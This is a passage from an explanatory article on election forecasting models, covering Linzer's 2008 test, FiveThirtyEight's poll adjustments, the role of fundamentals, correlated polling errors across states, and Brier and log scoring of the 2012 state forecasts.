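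That argument is good for forecasts made months ahead, when most of the uncertainty is drift. It is weak on the last day, when only the polls' errors remain. A model can also avoid the problem by estimating the extra error and the daily steps separately, as Tierney and Volfovsky later did. Neither of Linzer's reasons applies to the error that all polls share, which shrinking the samples would not represent properly.

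### The test on 2008

Linzer tested the model on the 2008 polls as if the campaign were still under way. He started four months before the vote and refitted the model every two weeks with the polls published by then, which totaled 1,731 by the end.

Before any polls were added, the early version of the Time-for-Change forecast missed Obama's two-party share by an average of 3.4 points per state, and the late version missed by 2.6. The late version had the wrong winner in Arkansas, Indiana, Missouri and North Carolina. By Election Day, adding polls had cut the average miss to 1.4 points, and the forecasts for 27 states were within 1 point. The model had the wrong winner only in Indiana, where its 90% range for Obama was 48.4% to 50.5% and he won 50.5%.

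Linzer then replaced the Time-for-Change forecast with a much cruder one, each state's average Democratic vote over the previous four elections. It missed by 4.2 points on average and had the wrong winner in nine states. Once the model included all the polls, the average miss was again 1.4 points. The choice of prior therefore didn't affect average accuracy on Election Day, but it did matter earlier. Two months before the vote, an Obama victory was nearly certain in the Time-for-Change version and had an 87% chance in the cruder one.

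Polls from four months before the election already improved both forecasts, by 0.3 points with the Time-for-Change prior and by one point with the cruder prior. Most of the improvement came in the last six weeks.

The ranges were less reliable than the averages. The 90% ranges contained the result in 80% to 90% of states for most of the campaign, but in fewer than 80% near the end, when there was little time left for opinion to drift and the ranges were narrower. Linzer blamed the rarely polled states. He also used the 2008 campaign to choose τ, so the test shows that the model can fit that election but doesn't show that it would do as well in a new one. Obama won by 7 points, so the election was fairly easy to call.

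### FiveThirtyEight's adjustments

Silver's 2012 model also relied less on history and more on polls as the vote approached, but it had more parts. He described them in a series of articles without publishing the full formula. He first averaged a state's polls, giving more weight to recent polls, large samples and firms with good records. He then adjusted the polls for each firm's house effect and for movement in the race since the interviews.

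Silver called this last step the trendline adjustment. In an explanation from the day of the vote, quoted in a forum post by DSeid (2012), he said that if Obama had gained a point or two nationally after Hurricane Sandy struck in the last week of October, state polls from before the storm might understate his support. Silver's model therefore shifted the older polls in line with the trend. Linzer's national term has much the same effect.

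Suppose the 50 to 45 poll in the invented state is older than the others, and the leader has since gained 2 points nationally. The adjustment raises the lead in that poll from 5 points to 7. The weighted average then rises from 2.8 to 3.3 points and, with a shared error of 3 points, the leader's win probability on Election Day rises from 79% to 83%.

Silver combined the adjusted polls with what he called fundamentals, which included each state's voting history and an index of several economic measures. The economic index lost weight as the election approached. He then calculated the national probability with a simulation in which states' errors were correlated. According to *Election Forecast* (Silver, 2012), the June launch article, Obama had about an 80% chance of winning an election held that day, but the outlook for November was much less certain.

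*Pay No Attention To Those Polls* (2012), a post on the political scientist Matthew Dickinson's blog, advised readers to ignore poll-based forecasts until the autumn because many voters had not yet thought about the candidates. Silver replied in the comments that his model already discounted early polls heavily. It started from a few ideas that had survived testing, such as that a poor economy hurts the president and that most voters stick to their party. If the polls still contradicted those ideas on Election Day, he would consider the ideas wrong.

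Dickinson's better objection, in *dickinson and silver take two* (2012), was that readers could not know how Silver had weighted the economic measures or which past elections he had used to test them. Silver agreed that the documentation was incomplete and said more was coming. Without full documentation, an outsider cannot rerun Silver's model with the fundamentals removed to find out what they contributed to the results.

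### Do fundamentals help once polls are plentiful?

Silver had little faith in forecasts made from fundamentals alone. The American Prospect quotes his finding that over 16 years such models had "almost no predictive power at all", despite claims that some explained as much as 90% of past results. He told Dickinson that a well-built model might explain about half. Wang went further and thought that polls make fundamentals unnecessary during the campaign, because polls measure opinion directly. He accepted that economic data help before then, when polls are scarce.

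How much fundamentals should count depends partly on how much error the polls share. Suppose that a forecast from history misses a state's two-party share by 2.6 points on average, as the late Time-for-Change forecast did in 2008. On the lead, that is a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If its errors are independent of the polls' errors, inverse-variance weighting gives it these shares of the final estimate in the invented state:

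| Assumptions about the polls | Weight on fundamentals |
|---|---|
| Election Day, no shared error | 7% |
| Election Day, shared error of 3 points | 22% |
| 20 days before, shared error of 3 points | 29% |

A forecaster who sets shared error to zero, as Wang did for tracking, has good reason to ignore fundamentals, but one who allows for shared error should give them some weight even on the last day. In the invented state, 20 days out, the leader's chance of winning falls from 75% to 66% if fundamentals imply a 2-point loss and rises to 86% if they imply a 6-point win.

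The 2012 presidential race could not show whether adding fundamentals to polls improves forecasts, because both favoured Obama. Daily Kos (2016), which later published Linzer's forecasts, noted that the two had "never really disagreed" in 2008 or 2012. Simple poll averages were also enough to pick nearly all the state winners. RealClearPolitics' averages got 49 of 50 states right, according to the political scientist Christopher Wlezien.

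The Senate races that year are more useful because the two sources disagreed about them. In *Feeding Karl Rove a bug*, written three days after the vote, Wang (2012) compared his probabilities with FiveThirtyEight's for the ten closest races.

| State | FiveThirtyEight, Democrat's chance | Wang, Democrat's chance | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 4% | 12% | Republican |
| Connecticut | 96% | 99.8% | Democrat |
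| Indiana | 70% | 84% | Democrat |
| Massachusetts | 94% | 96% | Democrat |
| Missouri | 98% | 96% | Democrat |
| Montana | 34% | 69% | Democrat |
| Nevada | 17% | 27% | Republican |
| North Dakota | 8% | 75% | Democrat |
| Virginia | 88% | 96% | Democrat |
| Wisconsin | 79% | 72% | Democrat |

Wang had the eventual winner ahead in all ten races, and FiveThirtyEight did in eight. Wang scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

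Wang reported Brier scores of 0.039 for himself and 0.221 for FiveThirtyEight, which would make Silver's Senate forecasts little better than coin tosses. Squaring and averaging the table's entries gives 0.035 for Wang but only 0.147 for FiveThirtyEight, so the table does not support the second figure. Wang's later paper also suggests that 0.221 is too high. It gives FiveThirtyEight a score of 0.045 over 30 Senate races, for a total of 1.35, while a score of 0.221 over the ten closest races alone would total 2.21.

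Wang still did much better, but only because of Montana and North Dakota. In the other eight races, FiveThirtyEight scored 0.023 and Wang 0.025. Wang's figures in the table differ slightly from those he published on Election Day. Princeton Election Consortium's *Senate prediction 2012 (Election Day final)* (2012) gave the Democrat in North Dakota a more than 90% chance of winning, against 75% in the later table. The earlier figures would have improved his score slightly.

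Wang suggested that the fundamentals "may have actively hurt the prediction". FiveThirtyEight's breakdown from mid-October supports this. In Montana, Democrat Jon Tester led by 0.6 points in the adjusted polls, but the fundamentals favoured Republican Denny Rehberg by 8 points, and the combined forecast had Rehberg ahead by 1.6. In North Dakota, the polls were tied, the fundamentals favoured the Republican by 10.5 points, and the combined forecast had the Republican ahead by 4.9. These figures imply that the fundamentals had about a quarter of the weight in Montana and nearly half in North Dakota.

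Silver's final forecast for Montana's Senate race had Rehberg winning by 1.5 points, with a 66% chance of victory, according to Flathead Memo's *Nate Silver 2012* (2014). Tester, the Democrat, won by 3.7 points. Events with a 34% chance happen about one time in three, so that race alone is weak evidence against Silver. The 8% chance he gave the Democrat in North Dakota is harder to excuse. In both states and in Indiana, the fundamentals pulled the forecast towards the Republican, but the Democrat won. The three misses are hardly independent, since Democratic Senate candidates did well that year in several states that usually vote Republican.

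The 2014 and 2016 elections, however, supported the use of fundamentals. In Princeton Election Consortium's *Senate Democrats are outperforming expectations* (2014), written in late summer, Wang argued that even the oldest poll measures opinion more directly than fundamentals do. He gave the Democrats a 70% chance of keeping the Senate, while forecasts that used fundamentals gave them between 32% and 42%. Over the following weeks the polls moved, and Dickinson observed that forecasts based only on polls were converging on the others, as he had predicted. Republicans won the Senate. In 2016 fundamentals predicted a closer presidential race than the polls did, and they were more accurate.

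Wang's 2012 result shows polls alone doing well in one year, in races that had fewer polls than the presidential swing states. It is a reason not to give fundamentals half the weight on the eve of an election, but it does not justify ignoring them in August. Forecasters still use them. FiftyPlusOne's model for the 2026 congressional elections combines polls with fundamentals and expert ratings of each race.

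## Errors that go the same way in many states

Allowing for a shared polling error of 3 points gives the leader in the invented state a 79% chance of winning it, whether the error affects only that state or every state. But a candidate has to win several states, and the chance of doing so depends heavily on whether the polls miss in the same direction everywhere.

### Two states at 79%

Suppose a second state has the same polling as the first, with a lead of 2.8 points and a standard error of 3.47. The leader has a 21% chance of losing each state. If the errors in the two states are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.21 × 0.21, or 4.4%.

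Now suppose the 3-point shared error is common to both states, perhaps because the same firms reach too few of the same kind of voter. Only the remaining 1.75 points of error is separate. The error correlation is 0 if the two errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. For two states with equal variances, it is the common part of the variance divided by the total:

error correlation = b² / (s² + b²) = 9 / 12.07 = 0.75

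A two-dimensional version of the normal curve then gives the chance of each combination.

| Outcome for the leader | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins both states | 62% | 71% |
| Wins only one | 33% | 16% |
| Loses both | 4% | 13% |

The leader wins each state 79% of the time in both columns. With correlated errors, however, a leader who loses the first state has a 61% chance of losing the second, up from 21%.

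Correlated errors hurt a leader who needs only one of the two states, because they make two upsets more likely, but they help a leader who needs both.

### Counting every combination

The 50 states and the District of Columbia can split between two candidates in 2⁵¹ ways, or about 2.3 quadrillion. Wang's method finds the probability of every electoral-vote total without listing them. He wrote each state as a small polynomial, where p is the probability of winning the state and E is its number of electoral votes:

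(1 − p) + p·x^E

The x has no value of its own. Its exponent keeps track of the electoral votes. For two states at 79%, one with 10 electoral votes and the other with 15, multiplying the polynomials gives:

(0.21 + 0.79x¹⁰)(0.21 + 0.79x¹⁵) = 0.04 + 0.17x¹⁰ + 0.17x¹⁵ + 0.62x²⁵

The number in front of each power of x is the probability of winning that many electoral votes, so the leader has a 62% chance of winning all 25. A computer can multiply in the remaining states one at a time and needs to store at most 539 numbers, one for each total from 0 to 538. Wang used the median of the resulting distribution as his daily estimate of the electoral vote.

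The method multiplies the states' probabilities, which is exact only if the states are independent. In the example, it gives a 4% chance of losing both states, but with a correlation of 0.75 the chance is 13%.

### Flipping a coin for each state

Jackman described a simpler procedure for his October 2012 forecast. For each state, the computer flips a coin weighted by Obama's probability of winning there and gives him the state's electoral votes if it lands heads. It adds up his votes, repeats the process about 10,000 times and counts how often he reaches 270. If the flips are independent, the result differs from that of Wang's polynomial only by chance, and with 10,000 runs the difference should be within about 1 percentage point.

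Jackman had already moved his state probabilities towards 50% to allow for shared error. Simulating each state independently with those probabilities would still miss much of that error's effect. For example, suppose the leader has 250 electoral votes from safe states and the opponent has 238. The other five states have 10 votes each and are all like the invented state. The leader needs to win two of them.

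| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.75 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins none or one, and loses the election | 0.8% | 12% | 21% |
| Wins two to four | 68% | 28% | 0% |
| Wins all five | 31% | 59% | 79% |
| Standard deviation of the leader's electoral votes | 9 | 16 | 20 |

Every column uses a 79% win probability for each state and has the same average, 289.5 electoral votes. Treating the states as independent produces too many elections near that average and too few sweeps.

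With sampling error alone, the leader would have a 94.5% chance in each state, and treating the states as independent would give the opponent about 1 chance in 23,000 of winning the election. Lowering the leader's chance in each state to 79% while keeping the states independent raises the opponent's chance to 0.8%, still far below the 12% that follows if all five states share the 3-point error. If the leader had only 220 safe electoral votes and needed all five states, assuming independence would understate the leader's chance, giving 31% instead of 59%.

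Jackman's published figures suggest that his calculation included the error that states share. The widened state probabilities in his HuffPost post ran from 71% for Obama in Ohio to 32% in North Carolina. If Iowa, Nevada and Wisconsin were also at 71%, and Obama had the 237 safe votes that Linzer counted, the polynomial, which treats states as independent, gives him a 92% chance of reaching 270, while Jackman put it in the low 70s.

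His coins were therefore probably not fully independent. Most likely, each run of his model drew one value for the bias of the whole polling industry and applied it to every state before flipping the coins. If all the states move together, Obama wins the presidency in almost exactly the runs where he wins Ohio, because the states where he was stronger did not add up to 270 electoral votes without it. Obama's chance in Ohio was 71%.

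In August 2008, a reader of Wang's site who signed as Mark S. ran a similar comparison, treating FiveThirtyEight's state probabilities for Obama's race against John McCain as independent. The polynomial gave Obama a 72% chance of winning, and 10,000 simulated elections gave 73%. FiveThirtyEight's own figure was 58%. Mark S. suggested that most of the uncertainty in the state probabilities came from possible national movement, which the independent calculation had treated as 51 separate uncertainties.

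### Moving every state by the same amount

The simplest way to add the shared error back is to assume that part of the polling error is the same in every state. This part is perfectly correlated across states, while the states' separate errors remain independent.

Wang's polynomial can account for errors shared across states with one extra step. He added the same number to every state's median lead, recalculated the distribution of electoral votes, repeated this for a range of shifts and averaged the results. He first published a test of the method on the Princeton Election Consortium website about two months before the 2008 election, using that day's polls. His later paper gave the same results.

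| Uniform shift in the lead | 68% range of Obama's electoral votes | 95% range | Chance of 270 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 280–312 (32 wide) | 267–328 (61 wide) | 96% |
| Up to 1 point either way | 279–314 (35 wide) | 264–332 (68 wide) | 94% |
| Up to 2 points either way | 275–319 (44 wide) | 259–341 (82 wide) | 90% |

The median was 298 electoral votes in all three cases. Wang called the added uncertainty modest and concluded that correlation between states did not matter for a snapshot. He regarded a uniform shift as the worst case, since real errors differ somewhat from state to state.

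The errors in this test were small, however, with a standard deviation of only 1.15 points if every shift between −2 and +2 points counts equally. Even so, McCain's chance rose from 4% to 10%. Judging by how much the ranges widened, each point of shift moved about 13 electoral votes. A normal curve with the corresponding spread matches all three of Wang's win probabilities to within a point, so it is reasonable to use it for a larger error. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the 68% range would be about 84 electoral votes wide and Obama's chance would be about 75%.

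Wang also argued that the polls already reflect how the states are related. Texas is more Republican than Colorado, Colorado more than Iowa, and Iowa more than New Jersey. If national opinion moves and the states keep their order, McCain can win Texas alone, Texas and Colorado, Texas, Colorado and Iowa, or all four, but he can't win Iowa without Colorado. The polls usually have the states in this order, so Wang saw no need to add a correlation between them.

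This argument is right about the order of the states, but it doesn't account for polling errors that all the states share. If every poll overstates Obama's lead by 3 points, the order is still correct, but he is actually behind in several states where the polls show him narrowly ahead. The order even makes a uniform error more dangerous, because the error can change the winner in the closest states all at once.

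Wang did use a uniform shift for his 2012 prediction of the November result, since he considered total correlation good enough for forecasts made far ahead. By the eve of the election, the shift's standard deviation had shrunk to about 0.5 points, while his state probabilities implied a standard error of 2 points. These figures imply an error correlation between states of about 0.06. If the whole 2-point error had been common to all states, Obama's Meta-Margin of 2.6 would have given him a 90% chance instead of the 99.2% Wang published. The choice of correlation therefore explains much of Wang's disagreement with Silver.

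The uniform swing that Linzer assumed between elections was a good approximation in 2020. *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (2020) found that adding 2 points to Hillary Clinton's 2016 share in every state would have predicted the result about as well as a full analysis of the polls. But *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) notes that small departures from uniform swing can decide a close election, as they did in 2016.

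### Simulating national, regional and state errors

Forecasters can allow for such departures by splitting the error into parts and drawing each part at random. In the invented state, the shared variance of 9 might consist of a national error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a regional one with a standard deviation of 1.66. The state's own error still has a standard deviation of 1.75, so the total variance is still 12.07 and the state's win probability is still 79%.

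One simulated election might go as follows:

1. The computer draws a national error of −2.0 points, which means that polls everywhere overstate the leader by 2 points.
2. It draws a regional error of −0.8 for the state and its neighbours.
3. It draws a separate error for each state, say +0.5 in the invented state and −1.0 next door.
4. It adds the errors to the polling lead of 2.8. The leader wins the invented state by 0.5 points and loses the neighbouring one by 1.0.
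5. It awards the electoral votes and starts again.

After 10,000 such elections, the leader's win probability is the fraction in which the leader reached 270 electoral votes. The electoral votes have to be totaled within each simulated election. Calculating each state's win percentage first and then simulating the states independently from those percentages would lose the correlation between states.

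With these numbers, the error correlation is 0.75 between two states in the same region and 0.52 between states in different regions. The leader loses both states about 10% of the time when they are in different regions, compared with 13% when they are in the same region.

FiveThirtyEight's 2008 simulations already included national and state errors. Wang (2008) objected in *A technical note* that the model had grown piece by piece, that outsiders could not test it and that simulation was unnecessary. Someone who thought opinion could move 2 points towards Obama, 2 points towards McCain or not at all could run the polynomial once for each case and average the three distributions. For a finer calculation, they could use steps of 0.1 points and weight each step by its probability.

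Wang was right that a simulation is unnecessary when the only shared error is national. For any given size of that error, the states are independent and the polynomial is exact, so its results can be averaged over the possible sizes. The state probabilities must leave out the national error, or the averaging counts it twice. This method becomes cumbersome when regions also have their own errors. One national and four regional shifts, each with 41 possible values, would need about 116 million separate calculations, while a simulation needs only four more random draws per election.

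Wang also thought that FiveThirtyEight ran too few simulations. Its chart of possible electoral-vote totals had many sharp spikes, which he suspected were chance variation. The probability of one exact total is hard to estimate from 10,000 draws, but Mark S. pointed out in the comments that correlation between states also produces spikes. Suppose the states that favour Obama more than Ohio have 273 electoral votes. If only national opinion can move, Obama gets 273 without Ohio or 293 with it, and nothing in between is possible. Mark S. did some calculations and saw no sign of an error in FiveThirtyEight's simulations. Wang accepted that the model was reasonable but still thought it needlessly imprecise.

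Wang also wrote, incorrectly, that when most state probabilities are intermediate, a sum of electoral votes weighted by win probability would be about as accurate as the simulations. The weighted sum gives the correct average, which is 289.5 in every column for the five-state election. But it does not give the spread, as another commenter pointed out. The spread depends on the correlation and determines the chance of losing.

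### How much the correlation changes the forecast

Correlation between states made a large difference in a model of the 2016 election. *Forecasting elections using compartmental models of infection* (Volkening, Linder and colleagues, 2020) used equations for the spread of disease, treating support for each party as an infection that passes between states. The simulations of 10,000 elections included random noise. Donald Trump won about 5% of the simulations when each state's noise was independent, and about 21% when noise of the same strength was correlated between states.

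They set the correlation between two states by comparing the states' populations. For a given group, such as Hispanic residents, they divided the smaller percentage by the larger, so states at 10% and 20% would have a correlation of 0.5. Each simulated election used one of three measures, chosen at random: the Black share of the population, the Hispanic share or the share without a college degree.

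An earlier version of Volkening and colleagues' code matched these figures to the wrong states but produced similar results. They concluded that Trump's chances improved because the noise was correlated at all, and that the particular demographic links mattered less. Their method gave every pair of states a positive correlation, even with the mismatch, so much of the effect could have come from errors that moved most states together.

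The effect was smaller but still considerable for 2024. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) estimated the correlations between states from polls, economic data and betting prices during that campaign. They found that two common factors explained most of the variation in voters' preferences across states, and that ignoring the correlations could distort a candidate's win probability by more than 10 percentage points.

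### Filling in a 50 by 50 matrix

The most general approach gives every pair of states its own correlation. It uses a covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each state. The diagonal contains each state's variance. Every other entry is a covariance, which is the correlation between two states multiplied by both of their standard deviations. A computer can use this table to draw errors for all the states at once from a multivariate normal distribution.

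For 50 states, the table has 50 variances and 1,225 covariances. We can't estimate them all from past results, because there have been only about 20 presidential elections since the Second World War, and the South voted very differently in some of the early ones. A matrix calculated directly from 20 elections would also imply that some combinations of states have no error at all, because 20 results can vary in at most 19 independent ways. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, say they knew they would need strong assumptions.

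*The Economist*'s 2020 forecast is a well-documented example. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, started from Linzer's model. A modeller publishing under the Twitter name pakremp (2016) had already extended it with correlated state priors and correlated polling errors. Heidemanns and his co-authors built their matrix in three steps:

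1. They calculated how strongly the states' past election results and other characteristics, such as education levels, were correlated.
2. They changed every negative correlation to zero.
3. They added a constant to every entry in the matrix, so that all states would tend to move together.

Suppose the pairwise correlations among three states are 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. The second step changes the −0.3 to zero. If the constant is 1, the diagonal entries rise from 1 to 2 and the others become 1.6, 1.0 and 1.1. Dividing by the new diagonal gives correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.55. Adding a constant to every entry is equivalent to adding the same independent national error, with that variance, to every state, so the matrix contains a national error as well as the similarities between particular states.

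The modellers chose the details so that the sizes of national and state swings looked reasonable. They used the matrix for the daily changes in opinion:

opinion today ~ multivariate Normal(opinion tomorrow, Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, and "opinion" is a list with one number for each state. The random walk runs backwards from Election Day, as in Linzer's model. They also used a rescaled Σ for the polling errors.

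That second use is convenient but may be wrong. Voters in two states may respond to the same news in the same way, yet the states' polls may have different problems, for instance if one state has far more polls by good firms. The modellers had too little data to estimate two separate matrices, and a shared matrix at least makes the errors go the same way in similar states.

### Pairs of states that moved in opposite directions

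FiveThirtyEight built its 2020 correlations differently. It published 40,000 simulated elections but not its code. For years, its simulations had correlated errors by demographic group. In one, the Democrat might do a few points better than expected among Mormons in every state, and in another the Republican might do better among Hispanic voters. States with similar populations therefore tended to shift in the same direction.

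Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician who worked on *The Economist*'s model, examined the file in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020). Some correlations were what he expected, such as 0.81 between Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Others were much lower, including 0.43 between Pennsylvania and its neighbour New Jersey, 0.03 between New Jersey and Alaska, and −0.42 between Washington and Mississippi.

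Because of these correlations, Trump won Alaska in only 58% of the simulations where he won New Jersey, but in 80% of those where he lost it. He won Mississippi in 31% of the simulations where he won Washington, and in 90% of the rest. Gelman thought the relationship should be the reverse, because a Trump victory in a safely Democratic state would almost certainly mean that he was doing much better than expected nationwide.

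A forecaster needs the correlation between the errors in different states' forecasts, which come mostly from polling mistakes and late national swings. Mississippi and Washington are very different politically, and their votes have moved apart, but their forecasts can still be wrong in the same direction if the same firms polled both states. *The Economist*'s modellers changed negative correlations to zero for much the same reason.

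Low correlations can also make the state forecasts too uncertain. Suppose 50 equally large states each have an error variance of σ², and every pair has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the national average is:

national variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / 50]

If a forecaster wants a standard deviation of 3 points for the national lead, each state's lead needs a standard deviation of about 3.5 points when the correlation between state errors is 0.75. When the correlation is 0.25, each state needs 5.8 points, because more of the separate errors cancel in the national average. Gelman and colleagues suspected that low correlation was why FiveThirtyEight's 95% range for Joe Biden's share of the Florida vote ran from 42% to 60% in September 2020, which they considered implausibly wide for a swing state.

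Silver replied that FiveThirtyEight had based its correlations on detailed data about voters, and that the criticisms were more debatable than wrong. Gelman conceded that polling errors can go in opposite directions, as they did in some states in 2016. A commenter reasonably argued in FiveThirtyEight's defense that if a candidate wins a state by a margin that no plausible national swing could explain, something local may be responsible.

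Even so, FiveThirtyEight's model made a Republican who won New Jersey less likely to win Alaska, which is hard to defend. This probably had little effect on the overall forecast, because Trump won New Jersey in only about 1% of the simulations, and the swing states that decided most of them had sensible correlations with one another. FlowingData's *comparing correlation in the fivethirtyeight and economist election forecasts* (2020) shows that the two models mostly agreed about which states went together. It also shows a possible flaw in *The Economist*'s model, which had a correlation of only 0.2 between Hawaii and both Washington and Oregon, compared with about 0.7 in FiveThirtyEight's.

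### Faults in the Economist's model after launch

*The Economist* published its forecast in June 2020. A few weeks later, the model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the national popular vote, which its makers thought was too high. They found bugs in the code and raised the correlations between states, which made the national forecast less certain. The revised figure was 98%. They had tested the original version on the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections without noticing the problem, and had to explain the changes in public.

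Biden's win probability fell only from 99% to 98% because he was so far ahead that even a wider range of national outcomes included few defeats. Higher correlations matter much more when the trailing candidate is 2 or 3 points behind, as Romney was in 2012.

A second round of checks in October showed that the model's ranges were too narrow for some states. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* compares the model's predictions with all 150 state results from the three earlier elections. Nearly 10% of the results fell outside the 95% ranges, about twice as many as expected, and a couple were 3 or 4 standard deviations from the prediction. The misses favoured Democrats in some states and Republicans in others, so a larger national error would not have fixed them. Giving the errors fatter tails improved the match only slightly.

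The modellers overlooked this because they were checking the swing states and the electoral vote. The bad misses were mostly in places such as Hawaii and Wyoming, where nobody doubted the winner. One reader noticed that nearly all the states with bad misses had few polls.

*Concerns with our Economist election forecast* noted that the model's forecasts were almost as certain in states with few polls as in Florida or Pennsylvania, because it relied on national polls and on how each state had voted relative to the country in past elections. In South Dakota, which had a single poll, the model gave Trump more than a 99% chance of winning, while FiveThirtyEight gave Biden a 6% chance. As with Linzer's model, that confidence is justified only if the state still moves with the rest of the country.

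The modellers also worried that the state polls might have no effect on the model's estimates, so they added 4 points to Biden's share in every Pennsylvania poll and ran it again. The estimate for Pennsylvania rose by about 3 points. They found this reasonable, because all the polls in a state can be wrong together and the estimate should not move by the full 4 points. Running the model with only state polls, or only national polls, gave much the same forecasts as using both, and they could not fully explain why.

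## How the 2012 state probabilities scored

By the morning of 6 November 2012, the forecasters agreed on the likely winner of almost every state but differed in how confident they were. The table gives Obama's chance of winning each of the nine states that Linzer had counted as undecided two weeks earlier. The probabilities come from Gwern's *2012 election predictions*, and the margins from the Federal Election Commission's *Comparative Presidential General Election Statistics, 2000-2012*. Andrew Ferguson was Wang's collaborator. Intrade was a betting site, and its figures are the opening prices on Election Day for contracts on each state, which can serve as rough probabilities.

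| State | Obama's margin | Silver | Linzer | Jackman | Wang and Ferguson | DeSart and Holbrook | Intrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | +0.9 | 50% | 60% | 52% | 50% | 49% | 33% |
| North Carolina | −2.0 | 26% | 9% | 28% | 16% | 7% | 23% |
| Virginia | +3.9 | 79% | 98% | 78% | 84% | 51% | 58% |
| Colorado | +5.4 | 80% | 98% | 77% | 84% | 52% | 56% |
| Iowa | +5.8 | 84% | 99.7% | 84% | 84% | 77% | 66% |
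| New Hampshire | +5.6 | 85% | 99.8% | 83% | 84% | 76% | 65% |
| Ohio | +3.0 | 91% | 99.9% | 93% | 93% | 70% | 66% |
| Nevada | +6.7 | 93% | 99.9% | 91% | 99% | 77% | 84% |
| Wisconsin | +6.9 | 97% | over 99.9% | 97% | 99% | 86% | 75% |

Silver's and Jackman's probabilities were within 3 percentage points of each other in every state. Wang gave Obama an 84% chance in four states because Obama's median lead in each was 2 points and Wang used a standard error of 2 points. Linzer's estimated leads were about the same size as the others', but his standard errors were roughly half as large, so his probabilities were much closer to 0 or 100%.

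All of them except the bettors on Intrade rated Florida a toss-up. Several polls came out that morning and moved Wang's median to about zero. He broke the tie with a mean, which favoured Romney, and wrote in *Presidential prediction 2012* that he was "prepared to lose the coin toss" (Wang, 2012). Silver gave Obama a 50.3% chance, according to Votamatic's *Election Day Forecast*. Jackman gave him 59% in his HuffPost post that morning and 52% after his last run of the model.

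### Counting correct calls

Most press coverage after the election counted the states each forecaster had called correctly. Silver, Linzer and Jackman got every state right. *Stanford professor correctly called 332 electoral votes for Obama* (McClure, 2012) also credited Wang with a perfect record, although Wang had missed Florida. Jackman told McClure that the forecasters had been "staggeringly right".

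Picking the winner of every state in 2012 was easier than it sounds. The political scientist Josh Putnam did it with a weighted average of polls that did not model the economy, house effects or drift. His final update, Frontloading HQ's *The Electoral College Map* (2012), had Obama ahead by 0.16 points in Florida and 1.75 in Colorado. The simple averages at RealClearPolitics missed only Florida. A forecast that every state would vote as it did in 2008 would have been right in 49 of 51 contests, missing Indiana and North Carolina.

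Linzer wrote on Election Day that averaging polls the night before a vote "isn't all that hard", since everyone was using much the same data. Counting correct calls also leaves out the probabilities. Silver called Florida correctly and Wang did not, although their forecasts for the state were practically the same.

### Three scoring rules

The Brier score, which Wang used for the Senate races, does take the probabilities into account. For the states, an Obama win counts as 1 and a loss as 0:

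Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A penalty of zero is perfect. If the leader in the invented state wins, a forecaster who gave that candidate a 94.5% chance gets a penalty of 0.055², or 0.003, and one who gave 79% gets 0.21², or 0.044. If the leader loses, the penalties are 0.89 and 0.62.

Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is:

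p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. If the leader's true chance is 79%, the expected penalty is 0.166 for a forecast of 79% and 0.190 for a forecast of 94.5%. The difference is small, and the more confident forecaster scores better whenever the leader wins, which happens 79% of the time.

The log score is also proper. It adds up the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened:

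log score = sum of ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A perfect score is again zero, but worse scores are negative and have no lower limit. For the invented state, a 94.5% forecast scores −0.06 if the leader wins and −2.9 if the leader loses. A 100% forecast that turns out wrong scores minus infinity, which no number of later correct forecasts can offset.

Neither rule applies to a forecast such as "Obama will get 51.6% in Ohio". The usual measure for those is the root mean squared error, which is in percentage points:

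root mean squared error = √(average of (forecast share − actual share)²)

Because of the squaring, one miss of 6 points counts as much as nine misses of 2 points.

### The ranking on probabilities

Luke Muehlhauser and Gwern Branwen applied these rules to the 2012 forecasts in *Was Nate Silver the Most Accurate 2012 Election Pundit?* (2012). The table shows their Brier and log scores for the states and the District of Columbia. The middle column shows the Brier score for the nine close states alone.

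| Forecaster | Brier score, all contests | Brier score, nine close states | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzer | 0.0038 | 0.018 | −0.93 |
| Wang and Ferguson | 0.0076 | 0.043 | −1.75 |
| Silver | 0.0091 | 0.052 | −2.06 |
| Jackman | 0.0097 | 0.053 | −2.25 |
| DeSart and Holbrook | 0.0161 | 0.112 | −3.30 |
| Intrade | 0.0281 | 0.147 | −5.72 |
| Repeat of 2008 | 0.0392 | 0.111 | minus infinity |
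| Margin of Error | 0.0508 | 0.164 | −10.21 |
| Coin flip | 0.2500 | 0.250 | −35.4 |

Margin of Error was a simple model that relied almost entirely on the economy and the president's approval rating.

DeSart and Holbrook's published scores are too good because the dataset lists Obama's chance of winning Virginia as 100%. Their own page gave 50.9%, which Gwern had copied into the project notes. Correcting the figure raises their Brier score from 0.016 to about 0.021 but leaves them in fifth place. The nine-state column uses the corrected figure, and there they score no better than a forecast that repeats the 2008 results.

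The six forecasters rank in the same order in all three columns. If the states were independent, the log score would be the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the complete list of winners. On that assumption, Linzer gave the actual result a 39% chance, Wang 17%, Silver 13%, Jackman 10% and Intrade 0.3%.

Intrade did badly partly because few people traded in the state markets. Its traders also underestimated favourites' chances, a well-known pattern in betting markets called the long-shot bias. People had told Gwern that Intrade would come out about level with Silver and Wang once the prices were corrected for this bias. He scored the uncorrected prices, arguing that a biased market's score should include its bias.

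### Silver's score by hand

It takes a few lines of arithmetic to reproduce Silver's 0.0091, using the whole percentages he published.

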